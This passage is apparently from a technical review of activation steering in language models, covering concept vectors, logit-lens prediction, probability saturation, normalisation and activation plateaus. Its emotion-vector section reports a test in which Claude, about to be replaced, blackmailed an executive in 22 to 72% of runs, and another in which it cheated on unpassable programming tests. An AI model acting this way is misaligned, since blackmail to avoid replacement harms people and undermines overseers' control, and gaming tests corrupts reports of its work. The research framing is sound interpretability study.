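The cosines are averages for emotions and medians for mathematics, and the ranks for mathematics exclude names that are also everyday words, such as "ring". Two unrelated directions in these models typically have a cosine of about 0.015 in absolute value, so the mathematical vectors are close to perpendicular to their writing vectors. Even the emotion vectors are far from parallel to theirs. Adding the writing vector itself gave the name a median rank of 1 in every group.

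The difference between the groups seems to come more from the cosine than from mathematics itself. For the ten mathematical concepts with the largest cosines, which were comparable to those of emotions, the median rank of the concept's name was 13 in the smaller model and 131 in the larger one. Gangloff explains that adding a vector moves the activation along the writing vector only in proportion to the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02, the concept vector has to be 50 to 100 times as long as the writing vector to have the same effect on the name, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. For emotions, it has to be 11 to 18 times as long.

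A model can use a concept vector even when the vector's cosine with the direction that raises the output fastest is near zero. Suppose the disturbance in the earlier example is stronger, so that x₁ = s + 10n and x₂ = n, and the network outputs y = x₁ − 10x₂, which equals s. Any change in joy moves the activation along (1, 0) and changes the output by the same amount. The direction that raises y fastest is (1, −10), whose cosine with (1, 0) is only about 0.1. This low cosine means that a vector of the same length along (1, −10) would move the output about ten times as far.

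The comparison itself also has limits. Only 15 of its 136 mathematical concepts have single-token names. For the others, Gangloff used the first token of the name, so "metric" stood in for "metric space". The single-token results show the same gap, but they rest on few concepts. Writing a concept's name is also a narrow kind of expression, since someone can use induction for a whole page without writing the word.

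### A readout that moves while the text does not

Gangloff therefore also looked at what the steered models wrote. The steering strength is a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the steered layer. In one experiment, the prompts led the model to write about a concept such as a group, and Gangloff added the vector of a more general concept, such as a monoid. In another, the prompts were plain questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week.

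Gangloff first measured the effect of steering internally, by feeding each finished text back into the unsteered model, averaging the activations and taking their component along the concept vector. This component changed with steering strength only within a limited range. Weaker steering had no effect, and stronger steering made the texts incoherent. The range was 0.15 to 0.55 in the larger model. In the smaller model, it was 0.36 to 0.55 when adding the vector and 0.24 to 0.55 when subtracting it.

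The readout was uninformative in the incoherent texts. Very strong subtraction of a concept raised its readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations instead of lowering it, and the readouts of other concepts rose too. This illustrates why an internal measure needs an external check.

For the external check, another language model compared steered and unsteered texts without labels showing which was which. Gangloff first tested this judge by inserting sentences into unsteered answers. Adding one sentence about the concept, without naming it, raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations and gave a net score of +0.33, on a scale where +1 means the judge always picked the edited text. Sentences about an unrelated concept left the judge's score near zero. Steering at strength 0.55 raised the readout more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's score stayed between 0.00 and +0.01, and it rated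 the two texts the same in 95 to 98% of comparisons.

So steering changed the text in a way that was measurable in the model's own activations, but the judge found no added mathematics. The effect was a little clearer where the concept was already relevant. In the 7B model, adding the more general concept raised the frequency of its name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. The judge didn't detect the additions but did detect the removals, which scored −0.18, compared with −0.11 for random directions. Its failure to detect the additions is weak evidence against an effect, because on these texts it had also failed to recognise inserted sentences that didn't name the concept.

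The plain questions are also a hard test, because a competent model has no reason to bring up groups when asked about the seconds in a week, and it may be right not to do so even when steered. Gangloff anticipated this, noting that mathematical concepts are rigid whereas almost any text can be made more emotional. Still, the experiment shows how automatic evaluation can mislead. A researcher who measured only the internal readout would have reported that steering worked for 48 of the 53 concepts in the larger model.

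The concept vectors also had problems detecting concepts in text. Gangloff measured how often a text about a concept scored higher on that concept's vector than a text about something else. The rate was 72 to 79% in the middle and later layers, compared with 98% for a method based only on word counts. Averaging activations over the whole text instead of using only the last token raised the rate to at least 95%, but averaging the input embeddings already gave 90%.

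The vectors also did not reflect which objects fall under a definition. The integers form an abelian group, in which the order of the operation doesn't matter, and the six symmetries of a triangle do not. Yet texts about the triangle's symmetries scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers. A probe trained on statements such as "x is a c" got all 72 comparisons of this kind right in the 32B model, so the information was in the model. A difference of means also captured much of it when Gangloff took the activations at the object's name in questions like "Is x a c?". These vectors separated members from non-members with a score of 0.82 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, while the ordinary concept vectors scored 0.44 to 0.52 on the same questions. The weakness therefore comes largely from the choice of texts and token, and the steering results may reflect that choice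 more than whether these models have directions for mathematical concepts.

### Emotion vectors

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues is a much more favourable case for steering. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts, to try to remove the kind of nuisance variation that spoils a difference of means.

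In one experiment, Claude chose between every pair of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its preferences into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

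They then steered on the tokens of half the activities and left the other half as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's natural activation had predicted preferences. This is better evidence that the model uses the vectors than a steering effect alone, because it links the effects of steering to what the vectors predict without it. But it doesn't show that each vector has its own role. If the vectors differed mainly in how positive they were, a single good–bad direction could produce the same correlation.

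The best-known result comes from a test in which Claude played an email assistant. It learned that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, relative to the average length of the activations, raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength gave 66%, and either subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced the rate to 0%.

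Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because a strength of 0.05 is small, opposite signs had opposite effects, and the resulting behaviour required planning. Positivity doesn't explain it either, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. The researchers also ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each without steering, and found more "desperate" activation on the versions that produced more blackmail. Six prompts are too few to establish much on their own, but this result agrees with the intervention. The vector may still represent something close to desperation, such as urgency, since "urgent" is among the tokens it promotes most.

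The blackmail rate was an imperfect measure because it could fall even as steering had a larger effect. With strong steering against "calm", Claude often told the whole company about the affair, which doesn't count as blackmail. Steering towards "angry" raised the rate up to a strength of about 0.025 and then lowered it, apparently because a very angry Alex exposed the affair instead of using it as leverage.

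Results were similar in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1 and in about 70% when they added it. In one example at a strength of 0.05, Claude cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a test based on emotional words would have missed the effect.

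The two studies differ in their models, layers and measurements, so their results don't show that emotion vectors work and mathematical ones don't. Gangloff calls the comparison only indicative, and did not evaluate the emotion vectors with the same judge. One hypothesis in that paper is that emotional tone affects most of the words in a text, while many words in a mathematical text are connectives such as "therefore" that have little to do with the concept. If so, averaging over texts will tend to produce vectors that steer better for emotions, even if the model represents mathematical concepts equally well.

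### Predicting which vectors will steer

If a vector's effect depends on its alignment with the output, it should be possible to predict which concepts can be steered before trying to steer them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) does this with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it were the last one. The measure requires no training. It uses prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and is the share of these prompts for which the lens already ranks the right token first.

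Billa compared this measure with how much a difference-of-means vector raised the probability of a target answer. Across 24 sets of prompts with the same format, each with two possible classes of answer, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 8B, for example, continents scored 0.70 on the logit lens, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

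The correlation depends heavily on the prompts having matched formats. Across families of prompts that differed in structure and in the number of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The predictor is more useful for choosing a layer for a single concept, where correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. In Gemma 2 2B, vectors for facts worked only in late layers, such as the 22nd of 26. They had no effect at the middle layer, a common default for steering.

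A small nonlinear network trained on layer 15 gave the right answer on more than 70% of the prompts in each of the five main families, while the logit lens got none right. Billa concludes that the concepts were present at that depth in a form that simple addition can't use. That is plausible, but the trained network may have computed some of the answers itself. If it learned to map an activation for Paris to "France", its success would show only that Paris was represented.

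The high correlations are also less surprising than they look, because the logit lens and the steering test measure almost the same thing near the end of the network. The logit lens measures how directly an activation promotes a token, and the steering test measures whether a vector promotes a token. The result therefore supports the view that alignment with the output makes a vector effective for steering, but it provides little evidence about whether the model uses the vector to represent the concept.

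In a small experiment, *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) used the Jacobian lens in reverse to build steering vectors for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from a few words related to the desired behaviour. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for complex ones that a few words can't express, which suggests a limit to this approach. No single token stands for a complex behaviour like cheating on a programming test, so neither a writing vector for a word nor a logit-lens score for a one-token answer could easily have predicted the "desperate" vector's effect.

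## How probabilities saturate as steering grows stronger

In the blackmail test on Claude, subtracting the "desperate" vector and adding the "calm" vector each reduced the blackmail rate to 0%. These results don't show which vector had the stronger effect, because a rate can't fall below zero. Probabilities and most scores have lower and upper limits, and when a measurement is already near one, even strong steering toward that limit hardly changes it.

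### The sigmoid curve

Suppose a model chooses between a joyful continuation and a neutral one, and the log-odds of the joyful one are ℓ without steering. If steering with strength α adds ακ to the log-odds, where κ is the number of logits that one unit of steering adds, the probability of the joyful continuation becomes

p(α) = sigmoid(ℓ + ακ)

and the slope of this curve, with p short for p(α), is

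dp/dα = κp(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so the probability changes about 25 times as fast in the middle as near the ends.

A steering vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of an output multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, one of 0.01 to 0.027 and one of 0.99 to 0.996. The effect on the log-odds is the same each time, but the change in probability is 0.23, 0.017 or 0.006, depending on the starting probability.

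Anything that adds a constant number of logits per unit of strength produces this curve, even a random vector with a small κ, so a smooth S-shaped response to steering is not evidence that the vector represents the concept.

### Misleading comparisons

Strong steering makes different vectors hard to tell apart. Suppose two vectors have κ = 1 and κ = 3, and the joyful continuation of a prompt has probability 0.5 without steering. At α = 1, the vectors raise that probability to 0.73 and 0.95, a difference that is easy to see. At α = 5, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9999997. If a researcher sampled 50 texts at α = 5 with the weaker vector, there would be about a 71% chance that all 50 were joyful, which is the result the stronger vector would almost always produce.

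Saturation can also make two vectors appear to interfere with each other even when their effects on the logit add exactly. Suppose each vector adds 2 logits, again from a starting probability of 0.5. Either one alone raises the probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. Both together raise it to 0.98, a gain of 0.48, which is less than the 0.76 obtained by summing the separate gains. From a starting probability of 0.018, the same vectors appear to be synergistic, because each alone adds 0.10 and both together add 0.48.

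Null results are the most serious problem for claims about causal validity. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, and a refusal vector shifts the log-odds of refusal by 3, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 20. Adding the vector raises the refusal rate to 99.995%, and subtracting it lowers the rate only to 98%. Lowering the rate to 50% would take a shift of about 7. A small test set could easily show no change in either case, even if the model relies on this vector for every refusal.

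The same thing happens near zero, the floor for probabilities. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.001, adding 3 logits raises it to 0.02. A set of 32 sampled texts would still contain no instance of the behaviour more than half the time. So when steering has no visible effect near a floor or ceiling, the model may not use the direction, or the measurement may be too insensitive to detect its effect. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, which is one reason to prefer them where researchers can compute them.

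Probabilities can be saturated even when their average is near 0.5. If half the prompts start at 0.01 and half at 0.99, the average is 0.50, and adding 1 to every logit raises it only to 0.51. The same change would raise a prompt at 0.50 to 0.73.

Still, saturation doesn't explain every odd result. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector raised the average probability from 0.57 to 0.83 when added, but lowered it only to 0.45 when subtracted. On a single sigmoid, that increase takes 1.3 logits, and subtracting 1.3 logits would have lowered the probability to about 0.27. Different starting points across the questions could account for the gap, or the vector may really have had unequal effects in the two directions.

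### Many tokens competing

A language model divides probability among tens of thousands of tokens. A vector that favours "joyful" probably also favours "happy", and the two compete for the same probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how token probabilities change as the steering strength α grows, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

In their setting, the vocabulary splits into groups of equal size with no overlap, and each group is a concept. Their example has nine letters, of which three are lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek. The text so far, or context, contains letters from only one group, but the next letter can come from any group. They make two main assumptions:

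- The probability of a next token z depends only on whether the context belongs to the same group. It is a_z if so and a smaller number b_z if not.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

The model stores one freely adjustable vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, with no attention or layers. The steering vector v is the mean h of contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean h of an equal number that don't.

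Because the logits are Wh, steering changes them by αWv. The softmax turns that addition into a multiplication, so the steered probability of token z is

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the contexts with the concept minus its average after the contexts without it. It measures how much more the model expects z when the concept is present.

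Suppose each of the nine letters has probability 0.3 after a context from its own group and 1/60 after any other context. Steering towards lowercase then gives every lowercase letter an M of log 18, or about 2.9. If all the comparison contexts are uppercase, uppercase letters have an M of about −2.9 and Greek letters have an M of 0. If half are uppercase and half are Greek, the letters in both groups have an M of about −1.45. The choice of comparison contexts therefore determines which alternatives the vector suppresses.

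The probability of each token changes at the rate

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. With only two tokens, whose M values are κ and 0, this reduces to κp(1 − p). A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average. But the average itself keeps rising with α, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M. Sooner or later it overtakes every token except those with the highest M.

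The paper's first result is that as the steering strength α increases, the probabilities of target-concept tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and those of non-target tokens with the lowest M fall throughout. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls. Target tokens peak at a larger α than other tokens because their M is positive, while other tokens have zero or negative M.

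Three tokens are enough to see it. Suppose "joyful" and "happy" belong to the target concept and "fine" does not.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "joyful" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| "happy" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| "fine" | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| "joyful" or "happy" | | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.997 |

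The probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of α ≈ 2.2, where "joyful" and "fine" are equally likely. A researcher who tracked only "happy" would conclude that steering beyond this point makes joyful words less likely, even though their total probability keeps rising as α increases.

For the second result, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that this combined probability equals sigmoid(ℓ + ν(α)), where ℓ is the starting log-odds of the concept as a whole. The function ν(α) replaces ακ, and its slope is the average M of the concept's tokens minus the average M of all other tokens. For the target concept, this slope is always positive, so the concept's probability always rises with α. But the slope varies, and in the example it goes from about 1.05 at α = 0 towards 2 as probability shifts from "happy" to "joyful". So even if a model's logits are perfectly linear in α, the curve is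 an exact sigmoid only if one stretches the α axis to fit.

If every token of a concept has a lower M than all tokens outside it, the concept's probability falls as α rises. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, the paper's formula implies that the concept's probability goes to zero under strong steering in either direction, although the paper describes this as a return to the unsteered value.

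The third result is about the cost of steering. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so it is low when the model predicts text well. For small α, steering raises it by approximately

½ Var(M) α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M across tokens drawn from the unsteered model, averaged over contexts. In the three-token example the variance is 0.19. Steering at α = 0.1 then costs about 0.001, and α = 1 costs about 0.12, a little more than the approximation gives.

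The change in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. The paper concludes that steering necessarily degrades performance. This follows if training is perfect, but a real model is not exactly at the minimum, so a very small amount of steering could in principle improve its predictions. Cross-entropy is also a slightly unfair measure of steering, since a model steered toward joy should predict ordinary text less well even if its own writing is fine.

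### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then checked these predictions on eleven transformers, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 3 with 7 or 8 billion. They tested twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

As α increased to 200, the probabilities of most of the eight tokens that ended up most probable rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. In the middle and late layers, these tokens usually suited the concept. For joy, for example, they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In early layers, fewer of them were related to the concept.

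The rise and fall in probability is a fairly weak test of the theory, because it can appear whenever the logits entering a softmax grow at different rates. A stricter test is whether M predicts which tokens end up most probable. It did when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers, presumably because later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the output.

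To estimate the probability of a concept, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion expressed the concept. Most of the curves of probability against strength were sigmoidal. They were erratic when the researchers steered early layers, less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models, and less clean for lying than for joy. At some strengths, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated into strings of them.

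In one deviation from the usual pattern, the measured probability rose, dipped and rose again as the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil. The early rise came from the judge, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of related words that shouldn't count, removed most of it. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, but a small base model used as a judge gave unreliable ones.

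Cross-entropy matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model. It levelled off at very large strengths, because normalisation makes the output depend on the vector instead of the prompt. The paper suggests searching among strengths below the point where a few tokens take most of the probability, then choosing the one that expresses the concept most strongly with an acceptable loss of quality.

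### Steering as a change in belief

Examples in the prompt also change a model's behaviour. If a prompt contains fifty questions answered as a psychopath would, the model may answer the next one the same way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that examples and steering both change the model's belief that a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies.

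Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. In their account, steering changes the prior and examples supply the evidence:

log-odds = κα + b + γNˢ

Here b is the log-odds without steering or examples, N is the number of examples, and γ scales their effect. The exponent s is below 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

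The linear term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the model's belief in the concept is sigmoid(w · h + c), adding αv to h adds α(w · v) to the log-odds whatever the prompt, so κ = w · v. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona's probability to reach 50%. With b = −6, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, this takes 36 examples without steering, but only 16 if steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

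Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, and it answered yes or no. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely would gain little on average.

In Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The predicted and actual numbers of examples needed for the model to adopt the persona correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models. On a different task, which required learning permuted labels for the sentiment of financial news, the correlation was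 0.96.

These correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. Many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so those left out of the fit usually had close neighbours in it. Two S-shaped surfaces that both run from near 0 to near 1 will also correlate well even if they differ in detail. The finding that steering and examples add in log-odds is more informative, because the data could easily have contradicted it. But two separate mechanisms that each add to the logit of the persona's answer would give the same result, so the finding doesn't show that steering and examples act on a single belief.

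The formula also holds only within limits. For psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers fitted the formula to steering strengths between −3 and 3, and for the two nihilistic personas between −1.5 and 1.5. Much stronger steering returned the model's answers to chance, even with many examples in the prompt. With long prompts and moderate steering, the probability was near its ceiling at every strength, so steering seemed to have little effect. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which it describes better than individual cases.

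In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied steering beyond the linear range. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that shows the concept and a matched one that shows its opposite, and measured the difference between their log-probabilities. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this difference at first grew linearly with steering strength, then curved and flattened out.

Log-odds have no ceiling, so the flattening can't come from the sigmoid and something inside the network must be limiting the effect. Xu and colleagues attribute it to activations leaving the region where natural activations lie. Their formula multiplies the linear term by a factor that shrinks as this happens, and it explains more than 95% of the variance in most settings. But the factor has three adjustable parameters for positive strengths and three more for negative ones, so the good fit is better evidence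 for the shape of the curve than for their explanation.

### Local derivatives in image classifiers

Flattening inside the network is also a problem for the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues use to test concepts in image classifiers. For a picture with activation h and a concept vector v, it is

S = ∇y(h) · v

where y is the logit of a class such as "zebra" and ∇y is its gradient. Judged by how often S was positive, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

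Measuring logits instead of probabilities avoids the simplest kind of saturation. If a classifier assigns a 99.9% probability to "zebra" and the derivative of the logit is κ, the derivative of the probability is only about 0.001κ. But using logits doesn't help if the logit has also stopped responding to stripes.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single unit:

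f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Let x be the amount of stripes in a picture. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the output would be 0 without any stripes.

Counting the signs of derivatives makes this worse. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a derivative of zero counts the same as a negative one, so a saturated concept can score as if it opposed the class. Small errors in the concept vector can also flip the sign of a derivative close to zero, and the score may remain unstable even with more example pictures. They replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth function that gives about ½ when the derivative is near zero. This makes the score more stable, but a saturated concept would still score as neutral.

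The solution that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to add up the derivatives along a path. One chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and follows a straight line from there to the actual input x. For each input feature i, the integrated gradient is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-unit example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. More generally, the contributions of all the features always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

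Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, applied this idea to concept vectors. They note that a positive derivative could accompany a rise in probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and that the method of Kim and colleagues, which uses only the derivative's sign, treats both alike. This can make unimportant concepts look important and important ones look unimportant. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with colours unrelated to the answer. The sign-based test found colour significant in two of three layers, though the derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation. The integrated version, with a black image as the baseline, did not make this mistake.

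One of their baselines removes some amount λ of the concept from the activation. The integrated score then simplifies to

y(h) − y(h − λv)

where y can be a probability instead of a logit. This is the change in output from steering with strength −λ, so integrating the derivative along v gives the same answer as taking a finite step. The step has to be long enough to leave the flat region. In the one-unit example, moving from x = 2 to x = 1.2 still changes nothing. But a longer step is also more likely to produce an activation that no real picture would, so a researcher may have to choose between missing the effect and measuring an artificial one.

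### Judge scores and sampled text

Open-ended text has no single pair of logits to compare, so researchers often have another model grade it. *Persona* studies such as *Steering at the Source* (2026) commonly use a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly a text shows a trait and another for how coherent it is. These scores can also saturate, and may reach their limits well before the steered model's output does.

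Judges differ widely in how much of a scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which graded solutions to mathematical problems from 1 to 10, two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the range, while two Qwen models put most of theirs near 10. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tested whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, used two judges, one of which rarely gave the lowest score, zero. This raised the average score of the control conversations from 0.29 to 1.21, leaving less room between the control and the treatment, and 7 of the 24 effects changed sign. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, so the ranking was more reliable than the sizes of the effects.

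Neither of these studies involved steering, but the same problem can affect it. If a judge already gives unsteered text 85 out of 100 for optimism, no vector can add more than 15 points. Xu and colleagues ran into such a ceiling when they compared steering with fine-tuning. On Gemma 2 9B, five fine-tuning methods all scored 100% on a psychopathy questionnaire, so the questionnaire could not have shown any differences between them. On a power-seeking task scored from 0 to 4, the same five ranged from 3.39 to 3.59.

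Sampling adds another limit, because a token can become many times more likely and still be too rare to appear in the samples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Park and colleagues (2024) earlier found that steering left the probability of unrelated concepts roughly constant, even though it should change under Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory. They could be right, but they also mention that the probability of concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector may not change.

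Judge scores can fall rather than level off under strong steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout. The same trait score can therefore come from mild steering that works or from strong steering that has damaged the text. Only a minority of traits, mostly those involving formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

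This seems to conflict with the sigmoids of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, but the judges' instructions may explain much of the difference. Taimeskhanov's judge counted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A steered model that writes "happiness happiness happiness" would pass that test but probably do badly with a judge instructed to look for a joyful person. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) avoids both problems by using questions with fixed answers and measuring how fast the difference between two logits changes at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

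## How later layers limit the effect of steering

Xu and colleagues' log-odds curves suggest that something before the softmax also limits the effect of steering. Normalisation does this when the steering vector is very long. Feed-forward networks can absorb changes that are too small. A steered model also sometimes drifts off topic and then returns to the topic later in the text.

### Normalisation

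Normalisation rescales the copy of the activation that each later component receives, so the component responds to the activation's direction and not its length. The table shows the effect of increasing the steering strength α for the activation h = (3, 4) and the concept vector v = (1, 0).

| α | h + αv | Length | Cosine with v | Angle to v | Second entry after rescaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
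| 0 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0.60 | 53° | 0.80 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 10 | (13, 4) | 13.6 | 0.96 | 17° | 0.29 |
| 100 | (103, 4) | 103.1 | 0.999 | 2° | 0.04 |

The first 10 units of steering turn the activation by 36°, and the next 90 turn it by only 15°. As α grows, the components of the activation other than the one along v also shrink toward zero in the rescaled copy. If the logit of "joyful" were the first rescaled entry and the logit of "blue" the second, the log-odds of "joyful" over "blue" would rise from −0.20 to 0.66 at α = 10 and 0.96 at α = 100, but would stay below 1 however large α became.

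Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this for transformers. They write the steered logits as

y(α) = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

where W is the unembedding matrix and R(α) collects the effects of steering on what the later layers add. Each of these layers receives a normalised input, so its output stays within a fixed size however large α gets, and R(α) does too. Eventually αv is much longer than h and R(α) together, and the logits approach W · LN(v), or W · LN(−v) for negative steering. The prompt has dropped out of the formula.

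This limit is the logit lens applied to the vector itself, and calculating it requires no prompt. At α = 200, for example, a mathematics vector made words such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean" likely, and a medical vector made "cardiovascular" likely. Such results show which words the vector favours at the output layer, not how the model processes a prompt.

Many steering experiments stay far from this limit. If v is perpendicular to the activation and the added vector is s times as long as the activation, steering turns the activation by arctan(s). The strength of 0.05 that changed Claude's blackmail rate turns it by about 3°, and the top of Gangloff's range, 0.55, turns it by about 29°.

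### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment to find out whether direction or length encodes the concept. Probes given activations rescaled to length one did about as well as probes given the original activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance.

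So these concepts depend mostly on the activation's direction. This is compatible with "intensity as scaling", which is about the length of the concept's own component, because lengthening that component also turns the whole activation towards the concept.

They then compared two ways of steering to the same target cosine with v. One adds αv, with α chosen separately for each token, and the other rotates the activation without changing its length. Both produce the same direction, but at high targets rotation did much more damage, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and lowering scores on a general-knowledge test. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the steered concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

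Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If an activation starts out perpendicular to v, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks everything else in it to 71% of its former size. Lengthening the result by 20% brings that back to 86%, and reaching the same cosine by adding a multiple of v leaves the rest unchanged. The next component receives the same input in all three cases, because the activation is normalised first. But later layers add their own outputs to the stream, and the same output changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one.

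Length can't be the whole explanation, because restoring the original length after steering made little difference when the researchers used a single α for every token. They also steered only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through.

Steering with a single α also rotates some activations much more than others. With α = 5 and a v of length one, steering rotates an activation perpendicular to v by 45° if its length is 5, but by only 6° if its length is 50. Activation lengths vary particularly widely in Gemma models. If steering has little effect on average, this may be partly because it hardly rotated the longest activations.

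### Activation plateaus

Weak steering can also have little effect because many natural activations lie within an activation plateau, a region where small changes make almost no difference to later layers.

To find plateaus, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. They took the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer, replaced A with

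A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the model's final activation moved. If the later layers were linear, going 30% of the way from A to B would move the final activation 30% of the way as well. Instead, it barely moved at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then barely moved again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

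A stack of layers can produce such a jump even if each layer is smooth. Suppose, as a toy example, that every layer turns t into 3t² − 2t³, which pulls values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1.

| Layers passed | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

One layer barely changes the effect of steering. After four layers, steering from 0 to 0.3 has almost no effect, but steering to 0.6 has nearly its full effect.

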